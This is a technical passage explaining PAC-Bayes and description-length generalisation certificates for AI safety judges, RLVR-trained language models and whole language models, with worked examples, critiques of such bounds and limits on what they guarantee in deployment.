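Suppose a judge errs on 20% of new pairs but has memorised half of the 28,984 pairs in the sample. Its error on the sample will be about 10%, and an 80-bit description then gives a certified error of 12.2%. With a larger sample, the bound adds a smaller margin to the sample error, so it covers less of this underestimate.

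Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap, but Llama Guard may have trained on some of the certification prompts, with different responses. Meta reports in the *Llama Guard 3 8B* model card that the English training data used prompts from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) drew some of the prompts for *Aegis2.0* from the same dataset, and Ji and colleagues took prompts from Anthropic's related red-team collection, which people wrote to provoke unsafe answers.

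Memorising prompts would help a judge most on Aegis, where an unsafe prompt is enough to make the whole conversation unsafe. The judge could often give the right label without using the response. Memorisation would help less on BeaverTails, where the label depends on a response that may not have been in Llama Guard's training data.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training examples, many of them generated from seed prompts, but does not list their sources. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on public test prompts and 33.8% on newly written ones. This gap suggests contamination, although the new prompts may also have been harder.

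The safest remedy is to collect and label the certification pairs after the base model's release, because its developers can't have trained on examples that didn't exist yet.

### What "fixed generator" means

The generator is the system that produces the responses the judge reads. It must stay the same between certification and use, so changing its model or settings would require a new certificate.

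The responses in BeaverTails came from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023. A certified error of 17% on that benchmark is therefore a bound on how often the judge will disagree with annotators about Alpaca-7B's answers to provocative prompts. It gives no guarantee for a company's own assistant, whose unsafe answers may be rarer and harder to spot.

A generator can also be a mixture of models, as in Egida, whose responses came from ten. The certificate then holds for the mixture but not for each model separately. If ten models contributed equally, a judge with a 10% error rate overall could be wrong about every response from one of them. Lamb and colleagues list Mistral-7B as the generator for Aegis, but Ghosh and colleagues report that 5,200 of the 17,368 responses were refusals written by a second model, Gemma-2-27B. The Aegis certificates therefore apply to that mixture of ordinary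 answers and deliberate refusals.

To certify a judge for its own assistant, a company would need to sample prompts from its users, collect the assistant's responses and have people label them. If the company had fixed the judge before drawing this sample, the new certificate would need no complexity term.

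## Certifying a language model trained on prompts with verifiable rewards

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues published accuracy guarantees for language models that solve mathematics problems. Such a model samples each token of its solution from the probabilities it computes, so it may get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, whereas a safety judge gives a single verdict on each pair it reads. Zhu and colleagues use a prior based on description length, like the one for the judges, but their bound also has to allow for this randomness.

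### Learning from a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on prompts whose answers a program can check. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for programming, it runs the model's code on tests. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely.

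Researchers disagree about how well the resulting skill carries over to new prompts, and Zhu and colleagues cite studies on both sides. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* found that RLVR generalised better than supervised fine-tuning only for some combinations of model size and type of training question. A valid certificate would settle the question for one model and one source of prompts.

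A reward depends on which answer the model samples, and there are far too many possible answers to average over them exactly. Earlier guarantees for language models did not have to account for this randomness. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* bounded how well a model predicts existing text, and that loss is fixed for a given model and text.

### Separating the noise from the policy

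Zhu and colleagues handle this with the Gumbel-max trick, which samples using random numbers that do not depend on the model. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) explains the trick using visitors to a scientific poster. If 8 students and 2 professors arrive per hour on average, independently and at random, the first visitor is a student with probability 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8.

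A computer can choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 by simulating an arrival time for each and picking the one that arrives first. For each token, it draws a number X from an exponential distribution with mean 1 and divides it by the token's probability p to get the arrival time. Likely tokens tend to arrive sooner because their X is divided by a larger number. Picking the smallest X/p is the same as picking the largest ln p − ln X, and −ln X is known as Gumbel noise.

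Suppose the insurer's model has to write either "pay" or "investigate", and the computer draws X = 1.5 for "pay" and X = 0.6 for "investigate". A policy that gives "pay" a probability of 0.8 has arrival times of 1.5/0.8 = 1.9 and 0.6/0.2 = 3.0, so it writes "pay". A policy that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has arrival times of 3.0 and 1.2, so it writes "investigate". The two policies respond differently to the same noise, but each response is deterministic once the noise is known.

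For a longer answer, the computer draws noise in advance for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the answer. The model computes probabilities for the first token from the prompt, and the noise for that position determines which token it writes. It then does the same for each later token, given the prompt and the tokens already written. The whole answer is therefore a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the policy.

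We can therefore treat a prompt and its noise as one context. Training changes the policy but not the distribution of these contexts, so the usual argument for a list of policies applies.

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) had already used this idea for reinforcement learning, with the noise determining which state follows each action. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the noise behind an existing text and replays it on an altered model to show what that model would have written.

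Ordinary sampling produces answers with the same distribution, so the noise is needed only for the proof, though some software implements it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server that always gives the same answer to the same prompt and seed. It generates the Gumbel noise from the seed and controls rounding errors, which normally vary with the number of requests processed together. In one set of tests, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in repeatable mode.

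### The two errors in the theorem

Let A(h) be the probability that policy h answers a new prompt correctly, and let Â(h) be the share of correct answers when h writes n answers to each of m training prompts. Zhu and colleagues divide the difference between A(h) and Â(h) into two errors.

The prompt error arises because the m sampled prompts may be easier than prompts in general. For a given policy, each prompt has a fixed success rate between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality limits this error to the order of 1/√m. The answer error arises because the sampled answers may score higher than the policy's average on the same prompts. Given the prompts, the mn rewards are independent, so this error is of the order of 1/√(mn).

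Each error gets half of δ, which the prior then divides among the policies as before. If C is the length in bits of the file that describes the policy, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h at once,

A(h) ≥ Â(h) − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The 1 in the first bracket comes from the prompt error, and the 1/√n comes from the answer error. Sampling more answers to the same prompts reduces only the answer error, because it gives no information about other prompts.

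The theorem's bound is looser than it needs to be. If we average the n rewards for each prompt into one score, then for any fixed policy the m scores are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have mean A(h). The ordinary bound for a list therefore applies to them, and its margin has no 1/√n term. The theorem's margin is about twice as large as this one with one answer per prompt, and about an eighth larger with 64 answers.

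### The penalty for the mathematics model

The mathematics model is Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned with TinyLoRA, a method also used for some of the smallest safety judges. The update consists of 16 trained numbers for each of 249 matrices, or 3,984 in total, each rounded to one of five levels.

An arithmetic code, which uses fewer bits for common levels than for rare ones, stores the list of levels in 7,642 bits. The values of the five levels take another 80 bits. Zhu and colleagues tried ten different numbers of levels, so recording their choice takes 4 bits. The total is 7,726 bits, or just under a kilobyte.

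Running the model 64 times on all 456,285 training prompts would require 29 million answers, so its accuracy is instead estimated from 4,096 of them, drawn at random. Sampling the prompts adds a third error, which has no complexity term if the model is fixed before the draw. With δ = 0.05 divided among three errors, ln(2/δ) in the theorem becomes ln(3/δ), or 4.1 nats.

- The description contributes 7,726 × 0.693 = 5,355 nats, and 2 ln C contributes 17.9. Adding 4.1 gives 5,377.
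- The prompt error is √(5,377/912,570) = 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.
- The answer error is one eighth of that, or 1.0 points, because √64 = 8.
- The error from using 4,096 prompts is √(4.1/8,192) = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

The certified accuracy is therefore 10.9 points below the measured accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues report the best certificate among the ten numbers of levels. If they compared all ten versions on the same 4,096 prompts, they had not fixed the final model before drawing the prompts, so the calculation needs a small correction. Dividing the share of δ for this step by ten raises the last error from 2.2 to 2.8 points. The result still holds, because leaving out the unnecessary answer error subtracts more than the correction adds.

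### A large update for training, a small one for the bound

The bound is useful only if the description is very short. With 500,000 prompts, keeping the prompt error to 10 percentage points limits the description to about 10,000 nats, or 1.8 kilobytes. In a blog post about their work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Zhu and colleagues note that even the smallest standard LoRA update for a 4-billion-weight model is more than 500 times too large.

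But only the final policy needs a short description, so the learner can make much larger updates during training. Zhu and colleagues use this in a three-stage method called Progressive RLVR.

The method first trains a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B by RLVR, using an ordinary LoRA update of rank 64. It then trains a student to imitate the teacher. The student starts from the same base model, but its update has only the 3,984 TinyLoRA parameters, so it can store far less than the teacher's. Finally, the method rounds the student's parameters. The teacher's update adds nothing to the complexity term, because the decoder can rebuild the student without it.

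The student learns by on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares to a chess teacher grading each of a player's moves. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. The reward for a token is the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability minus that of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ −3.9.

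RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens, so the reward doesn't show where a mistake occurred. On-policy distillation gives a reward for every token. It also trains the student on the situations its own mistakes lead to, which a student that only copied the teacher's solutions might never encounter.

In Morris and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to perform as well. They attributed this to irrelevant details in the example solutions. On-policy distillation also gives detailed feedback, yet Zhu and colleagues' student model got about 10% more reward on mathematics with it than with direct RLVR, for the same number of training steps. Detailed feedback therefore seems to work with a tiny update as long as the feedback is about the student's own answers.

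Each stage ran for 200 steps of 64 prompts, so it used at most 12,800 prompts. The sample size in the bound can still be all 456,285 prompts, because the bound covers every policy on the list, including those trained on only part of the sample.

### Results in four domains

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate student for each of four domains. The general-knowledge prompts come from collections of medical, legal, scientific and other questions. In the text-to-SQL task, the model turns a question in English into a query in SQL, a language for searching databases.

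The table shows the same calculation for all four students, using the description lengths that Zhu and colleagues report. Errors are in percentage points.

| Domain | Training prompts | Description, bits | Prompt error | Answer error | Error from using 4,096 prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 4.9 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.7 |
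| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 8.3 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 6.0 |

These totals agree with the reported certificates, which are 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. The programming and general-knowledge students have shorter descriptions because more than 80% of their trained numbers round to the same near-zero level. Text-to-SQL has the longest description, but its total is the smallest because it has about five times as many prompts as the other domains.

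All four certificates exceed the base model's measured accuracy, by 9 to 51 points. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. Except in text-to-SQL, distillation and rounding lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, about as much as the bound then subtracts.

The largest improvement is on text-to-SQL, where Zhu and colleagues report an accuracy of about 4% for the base model and 64% for the student. An answer counts only if the model puts its query between the required tags, so the base model may have failed many questions it could otherwise have answered. Some of the certified gain could therefore come from learning the format. That would still be a real improvement for someone who needs the format, but it would be weaker evidence of better reasoning.

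Removing parts of the method made the certificates much worse. When Zhu and colleagues trained the TinyLoRA student directly by RLVR, without a teacher, the certificates fell by about 15 points on average. When they kept the teacher but gave the student a standard rank-1 LoRA update, the bound was vacuous at every level of rounding. The same LoRA update on a smaller base model, Qwen3.5-2B, gave a certificate only slightly above random guessing and below that model's accuracy before training.

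Rounding involved the same trade-off as it did for the safety judges. With only two levels, every version of the student lost too much accuracy to be useful. The best certificates came from an intermediate number of levels.

### Tasks with several turns

The text-to-SQL model can query the database up to five times before it gives its final answer, and each result affects what it writes next. The theorem still applies because the database always returns the same result for the same query, which makes the whole exchange a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the policy. The exchange counts as one context, as a robot's whole attempt does.

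The theorem also covers random environments, such as a simulated customer whose replies vary, if the replies can be written as a fixed function of the conversation so far and noise drawn independently of the policy. It does not cover environments that change over time, such as a live web service that behaves differently after the model is deployed.

### What the certificates apply to

Each certificate bounds the average accuracy of a single answer from the rounded student, on new prompts from the same source and at the sampling temperature used in the evaluation. The teacher is more accurate but has no certificate, so a company that deployed the teacher could not rely on the student's.

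For text-to-SQL, "the same source" means the same collection of 16,583 databases, with about 153 of the 2.5 million questions on each. The certificate covers new questions about these databases, but a company would usually want to know how the model will do on its own database. Treating each database as one context would raise the prompt error from 3.3 to about 41 points and leave the student's certificate at roughly 20%, still above the base model's 4%.

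As with the safety judges, the certificate could be too high if the base model had already trained on some of the prompts. Most of the prompts come from public collections that existed before Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026. Morris and colleagues raise the same possibility for Qwen models, which learned from unusually small updates on school mathematics problems.

Larger models have no certificates of this kind yet. Zhu and colleagues point out that many deployed models have far more than 4 billion weights, and that nobody has shown that such models can keep their accuracy with an update this short. There is some reason to expect the method to scale, however. The size of the base model does not appear in the bound, and Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of their best performance.

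## Comparison with a held-out test, and whether the bound explains generalisation

The insurer can avoid the complexity term by training its model on 8,000 of the 10,000 claims and testing the finished model on the other 2,000. The model then doesn't depend on the test claims, so the bound for a single policy applies, regardless of the model's size or how the insurer trained it.

Suppose the model agrees with the assessor on 97% of the test claims. The table compares the model's certificate with those of two policies that reach 97% agreement on all 10,000 claims.

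| Method | Hoeffding's form | kl form |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test on 2,000 claims | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| All 10,000 claims, prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 91.0% | 94.4% |
| All 10,000 claims, prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 78.3% | 86.0% |

The held-out test gives the best certificate in both columns, although it uses only a fifth of the claims. The model learns from 2,000 fewer examples and may be less accurate, but its agreement would have to drop from 97% to about 95.6% before its certificate fell to the 94.4% certified for the 100-bit policy. The insurer can't retrain on all the claims afterwards and keep the certificate, because it covers only the model that was tested.

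A short calculation shows when each method is better. For a policy fixed in advance and tested on m claims, kl(r‖R) is at most ln(1/δ)/m. For a policy chosen from a weighted list using all n claims, it is at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n. With equal agreement, the two bounds coincide when

ln(1/P(h)) = (n/m − 1) · ln(1/δ).

If an insurer holds out a fifth of its claims and works at 95% confidence, the break-even point between the bound and the held-out test is 12 nats, or about 17 bits. An insurer choosing among fewer than 160,000 equally weighted models therefore gets a better certificate by applying the bound to all its claims. An insurer that trains a neural network will almost always do better with a held-out test.

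### Published comparisons

Picard-Weibel and colleagues checked 14 certificates published by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in 2021, all using a prior trained on part of the data. For each, they calculated the bound that would have resulted from using the remaining data as a test set for the network at the prior's centre. This test bound was tighter than the certificate in 13 of the 14 cases, including three of the four below.

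| Data | PAC-Bayes bound on error | Test bound on error | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% |
| CIFAR, 15 layers, 70% of data for the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |

The median difference was about one percentage point. The test bounds appear to be reconstructions, since they match the values one gets if the held-out error is assumed to equal the published test error. Even so, an analyst who has already set data aside to evaluate a trained prior gains little from the PAC-Bayes step.

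Priors based on description length need no such split, which Lamb and colleagues count as an advantage because labelled safety data are scarce.

Their own experiment weakens this argument. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data and compared the resulting test bound with the PAC-Bayes certificate. At the smallest fractions, the PAC-Bayes certificate was tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test bound became the tighter of the two when around 10% of the data was held out on those two benchmarks, and around 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two stayed within three points of each other.

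The formula above gives broadly similar break-even points of about 4% for an 80-bit judge and 0.8% for a 528-bit judge, a typical size for the best-certified judges on Aegis. According to Picard-Weibel and colleagues, practitioners usually reserve 10 to 35% of their data for testing, and 10% of Egida is only 79 pairs.

With a held-out test, the update also doesn't need to be so small. Ordinary LoRA judges, which have no useful PAC-Bayes certificate, erred on at most about 11% of Egida test pairs. If one trained on four-fifths of the sample erred on 11% of the remaining 158 pairs, the kl form would limit its error to about 18%, compared with 36.0% for the best PAC-Bayes certificate.

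The certificate can still be useful for choosing between judges. Lamb and colleagues selected among nine versions of a Llama Guard 3 1B judge on each benchmark, either by the tightest certificate or by the lowest error on a 10% validation split. Average test error was 21.7% when they selected by certificate and 20.9% when they selected by validation error. Most of that difference came from Egida, where the errors were 20.4% and 16.8%, respectively.

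### What would count as an explanation

Lamb and colleagues also argue that a test bound does not help explain why a judge generalises. A thousand-bit update and a million-bit update get the same test bound if they make the same number of test errors, but their PAC-Bayes certificates differ greatly.

The certificates differ because the formula contains the description length, and they would differ even if description length had no effect on real judges. In these experiments, the judges with the longest descriptions had the lowest test error. The bound guarantees that a judge with a short description will have similar accuracy on the sample and on new contexts, but it doesn't imply that a long description will make the two differ.

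Nagarajan and Kolter list five things that a bound should do if it is to explain why deep networks generalise:

- It should be small, or at least non-vacuous.
- It should vary with the network's width and depth as the actual error does.
- It should apply to the network that ordinary training produces, without modification.
- It should get worse as more of the training labels are random.
- It should shrink with the sample size as fast as the actual error does.

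In 2019 they knew of no bound that did all five. A held-out test comes close, but only because it measures the error directly. To explain the small error, one also has to derive it from something about the network, its training or the data.

### What the prior has to supply

For a fixed λ, the minimum of λr(Q) + KL(Q‖P) over Q is −ln E_P[exp(−λr(h))], as shown in the derivation of the Gibbs posterior. This expression depends on the policies only through their empirical risks, so one could draw policies from the prior, score each on the sample, and compute the best possible certificate from the scores alone.

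Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that the same is true of most PAC-Bayes bounds, including the square-root and kl forms. If a posterior's weight is redistributed in proportion to the prior among policies with the same r(h), r(Q) stays the same and the divergence cannot increase. The best posterior therefore keeps the prior's relative weights among those policies. The theorem covers bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and its divergence from the prior, which excludes, for example, bounds that also use the variance of the losses.

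Suppose we replace all the assessor's decisions with coin tosses, and the prior's policies score just as well on the coin tosses as on the real decisions. The best certificate is then the same for both samples. It has to be valid for the coin tosses, where every policy has a true accuracy of 50%, so it will almost always be useless for the real decisions too. A good certificate therefore needs a prior that already fits real decisions better than noise. The theorem turns this advantage into a guarantee but doesn't explain why the prior has it.

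The prior's average score matters less than the probability it gives to the best policies. In one of Picard-Weibel and colleagues' examples, a prior divides its weight equally between a policy that makes no errors on 500 contexts and one that is wrong on half of them. This prior's average error is 25%, yet the simpler of Catoni's bounds, with λ = 100, limits the posterior's error to 6.2%. A prior concentrated on a single policy with 10% error has a lower average error, but its bound is higher, at 15.5%.

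How much probability is enough? Suppose a share F of the prior makes no errors on the sample and the rest is useless. The complexity term is then about ln(1/F), and Catoni's simpler bound at its best λ gives an error of at most √((ln(1/F) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). To guarantee an error of at most G, the prior needs

F ≥ exp(−2nG²)/δ.

For MNIST's 60,000 training images, a 1.5% guarantee and δ = 0.035, this is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker requirement that allows for a few errors. Under it, the prior must put at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² of its probability on networks with less than 1.65% error on the sample.

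They argue that this number, though tiny, is still hard to reach. A policy that guesses each digit independently would get below 1.65% error with probability less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even a prior that sorted the images perfectly into 20 groups, two for each digit, and then labelled the groups at random would do so with probability only about 10⁻²⁰.

The required share of prior probability depends heavily on the choice of bound, though. Picard-Weibel and colleagues analysed Catoni's simpler bound because it is easy to work with, and they acknowledge that tighter bounds would require less of the prior. With the kl form, the same 1.5% guarantee needs a share of only about 10⁻³⁹⁰ on error-free networks. The 20-group prior would easily meet this requirement, and so would one with 100 groups, whose chance of labelling them all correctly is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The remaining objection is that most of the sorting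 must be built into the prior without using the sample's labels.

Researchers disagree about whether untrained networks supply such a prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues point out that very wide networks with random weights become insensitive to their inputs as they get deeper, which would make the bound loose or vacuous. Gaussian-process estimates by Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that many ordinary architectures do favour the right answers on image data, but these estimates are not certified bounds.

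The theorem also helps explain why the KL divergence did not grow with the number of weights in the experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. For the best posterior, the divergence between distributions over millions of weights equals the divergence between two distributions of scores. Adding weights changes this divergence only by changing how well networks drawn from the prior perform.

### An easy problem on which uniform guarantees fail

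Nagarajan and Kolter's main example is a linear classifier simple enough to work out by hand. Each context has a few signal coordinates, which reveal its label of +1 or −1, and D coordinates of Gaussian noise, where D is much larger than the sample size n. The classifier's prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Training starts with all weights at zero and adds each example, multiplied by its label, to the weights. The signal parts reinforce one another, while the noise parts mostly don't, but the weights still retain a small amount of noise from every training example.

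With their choice of scales, the total multiplied by the correct label, which is positive for a right answer, comes out as follows:

| Context | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New context | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

For a new context, the noise contribution has a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). With 1,000 examples and a million noise coordinates, this is about 1, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 20,000 new contexts wrong, even though it gets every reversed training example wrong.

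Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample was as likely to be drawn as the original. On the reversed sample, this nearly perfect classifier has an empirical risk of 100%. A two-sided uniform guarantee must hold for every classifier that training might produce, on all samples except a share δ. The excluded samples are the same for all classifiers, but each classifier has its own reversed sample, and a share of δ is too small to cover enough of these reversed samples. The guarantee must therefore allow a margin of nearly 100 percentage points between empirical and true risk, even if the class contains only classifiers with tiny true error.

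The example assumes far more noise coordinates than training examples, and training without explicit regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. It also assumes a two-sided guarantee, because the reversed sample makes a good classifier look terrible. The insurer worries only about a bad classifier looking good, and the theorem doesn't rule out a guarantee that covers only that mistake.

Nagarajan and Kolter reply that existing PAC-Bayes bounds for fixed networks are effectively two-sided, because kl(r‖R) is large whenever r and R are far apart in either direction. For bounds that start from a noisy network and add a correction for removing the noise, they prove that the error guarantee in this example can't fall much below 22%, which is better than guessing but far above the true error.

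Other methods can certify this classifier. For example, setting its noise weights to zero gives a classifier with only a few nonzero weights, which has a good bound and agrees with the original on almost every new context. The surrogate method of Bazinet and colleagues could measure this agreement on fresh unlabelled contexts and so certify the original. This works because the method uses fresh contexts, which a uniform guarantee does not use.

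Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has small distortions around the training points.

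Their measurements on MNIST suggest a related problem for Gaussian priors. In a five-layer network trained on one image at a time, the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, while test error fell like n^−0.43. The complexity term of a Gaussian prior centred on the initial weights grows with the square of that distance, so with a fixed noise level, the penalty in the square-root form would shrink no faster than n^−0.1. Ten times as much data would cut the penalty by at most about a fifth, but cut the test error by almost two-thirds. Several published bounds that also multiply together the sizes of the layers' weights grew with the sample size, although they behaved better when training used larger batches.

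### A limitation specific to PAC-Bayes

Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved in 2020 that PAC-Bayes can fail on a problem that uniform convergence handles easily. The problem is learning a threshold on a line, such as the fraud score above which the insurer investigates a claim. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, so a modest sample is enough to learn one for any distribution of scores. But they showed that for every algorithm that learns thresholds, some distribution makes the PAC-Bayes bound arbitrarily large, even though some threshold makes no errors on it.

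This can happen with the uniform prior used earlier. Suppose nearly all fraud scores fall within an interval of width 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ around the correct threshold. An accurate posterior must concentrate on that interval, so its KL divergence from the prior is about 6,900 nats. With 10,000 claims, the kl form then guarantees an accuracy of only about 50%, while the VC bound is the same as for any other distribution. A prior concentrated on the interval would avoid this, but the insurer would need to know where the interval was.

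The failure occurs only when scores have unlimited precision. If a computer stores the threshold in 32 bits, there are at most 2³² possible thresholds, and giving them equal prior weight limits the complexity term to about 22 nats. So although the theorem rules out PAC-Bayes as a complete theory of what is learnable, it has little bearing on certificates for models that run on real hardware.

### Bounds for whole language models

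The best evidence that these bounds can help explain generalisation comes from compression. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues obtained tight bounds for image classifiers using a data-independent prior that favours compressible networks. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept the result but credit it more to the idea of compression, which is built into the prior, than to the PAC-Bayes theorem.

Lotfi and colleagues then extended the approach to language models, treating first documents and later tokens as the data points. Marc Finzi and colleagues sharpened the token-based bound in 2025. These bounds concern how well a model predicts text. The loss for each token is −ln of the probability that the model gave it, so lower is better. A model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability has a loss of ln V.

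Because the tokens in a document aren't independent, the theorem bounds the model's average prediction error if the text before each token stayed the same and only the next token were redrawn. The guarantee therefore covers new continuations of the training text, but not new documents.

Qiu and colleagues give the bound in the form

R ≤ r + C·ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C,

where Σ measures how much the losses vary and C is the complexity per token: the description length in nats, plus a small term for the confidence level, divided by the number of training tokens. R is the risk of a slightly altered model that mixes in a little uniform guessing, which prevents the loss from becoming infinite.

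Finzi and colleagues described each model by rounding its weights to 4 bits. A common rule for compute-efficient training is to use about 20 tokens per weight. At that ratio, C is 4 × 0.693/20, or 0.14 nats, for a model of any size. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the terms C·ln V and √(2C) add up to 2.0 nats, compared with a loss of 10.8 for uniform guessing. The bound is non-vacuous, but these two terms don't shrink as models grow.

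### Requential coding

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues published a code whose length doesn't depend directly on the number of weights. It builds on an older method, prequential coding, which describes a model by recording its training data, so that a decoder can repeat the training and arrive at the same model. But a prequential code must record every unpredictable detail of the text, including details from which the model learns nothing. For a model with 100 million weights and 2 billion training tokens, the prequential code was longer than the file of 32-bit weights.

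Requential coding trains a student model on text that the student generates. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from a random seed shared with the decoder. A teacher model, trained on real text, accepts one of the batches by a rule that makes the accepted batch look like a random sample from the teacher. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its number. The decoder can regenerate the batch from the seed and the number, so it can rebuild the student without the teacher.

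If Qₜ and Pₜ are the distributions of batches that the teacher and student would write at step t, recording the number takes on average at most

KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2·log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21 bits,

with the divergence also measured in bits. For batches of hundreds of thousands of tokens, only the first term matters.

Suppose the next word is either "pay" or "investigate", and the teacher and the student both give each word a probability of 0.5. Recording a particular word would take one bit, but the divergence is zero because a word sampled from the student follows the same distribution as one sampled from the teacher. If the teacher has learned to give "pay" a probability of 0.8 and the student still gives it 0.5, the divergence is 0.8·log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits. The code therefore grows only where the teacher's probabilities differ from the student's.

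Producing the actual file would be too slow to be practical, since the number of candidates to search doubles with every bit of divergence. The bound only requires that a short code exists, so Qiu and colleagues sample batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They estimate a 99% probability that the real code's length would differ from the calculated length by less than 1%.

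Qiu and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, over a roughly hundredfold range in the number of weights. They trained models with 1.7 million to 247 million weights on images and on web text read one character at a time. They also trained models with up to a billion weights on another web collection. For each dataset, they measured the code length at which a model matched the final loss of the smallest one. Combining up to eight models into an ensemble also shortened the code. Part of the advantage comes from computation, because the decoder does more work to rebuild a larger model.

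The bounds also improved with model size. With 2 billion characters of training text, the certified loss fell from 1.51 nats per character for the smallest model to 1.38 for the largest. Uniform guessing would give 4.56. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the code length per weight fell steadily, following a power law across the five largest models. The resulting bounds were tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even when Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding did not make the model worse. If the power law continues, the certified gap between training and population loss will shrink towards zero.

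These results satisfy more of Nagarajan and Kolter's requirements than the earlier bounds did. The bound is non-vacuous, improves with model size, and worsens when a model memorises its data. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its bound was best after about one pass. Models trained on random strings had short codes because the strings contained nothing to learn.

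The results also fit Nagarajan and Kolter's conjecture about small distortions around the training points. A student picks up accidental details from its batches too, but these come largely from the shared seed, which adds nothing to the code length.

Requential coding does not meet the requirement that the bound apply to an ordinarily trained network. The certificate covers the student but not the teacher, which learned from the real text in the usual way. Qiu and colleagues also measure how far the teacher is ahead of the student but do not derive it from a theory of training, so why the code is so short remains an open question. The code may still be longer than necessary, because it records everything the student has learned, including what it forgot in later training.

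## What the guarantee does not cover in deployment

A certificate from either a PAC-Bayes bound or a held-out test puts an upper limit on the average loss over contexts from the same source as the sample, scored against the same kind of label. Many possible failures after deployment barely change this average or are not measured by it.

### Rare failures

Suppose the insurer's policy always gets one kind of claim wrong, and that kind makes up one claim in 10,000. This lowers its accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 claims has about a 37% chance (0.9999 to the power 10,000) of containing no such claim. Over ten million claims, the policy would get about 1,000 claims of this kind wrong.

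For its error rate to be certified below one in 10,000, a policy fixed in advance must handle about 30,000 sampled claims without a mistake, and a policy of prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ must handle about 723,000. The insurer's 97% model can't qualify at any sample size, because it makes ordinary mistakes far too often.

One remedy is to use a separate loss that counts only serious mistakes, such as paying a large fraudulent claim. If the 97% model has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and made no serious mistakes on the 10,000 claims, its rate of serious mistakes is at most 0.72%. For a model fixed in advance, the limit is 0.03%, which still allows 3,000 serious mistakes in ten million claims.

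The loss can also measure cost. Suppose the worst possible mistake costs €1 million, and the average loss of a model fixed in advance is €300 per claim on the sample. Hoeffding's margin of 1.2 percentage points is then about €12,000 per claim, far more than the average loss. The kl form bounds the expected loss much more tightly, at about €940 per claim.

The insurer can deliberately collect more claims of a kind that worries it. If a fixed policy gets 300 randomly drawn claims of that kind right, its error rate on all claims of that kind is at most 1%, at 95% confidence. This works only for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

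### When the mix of contexts changes

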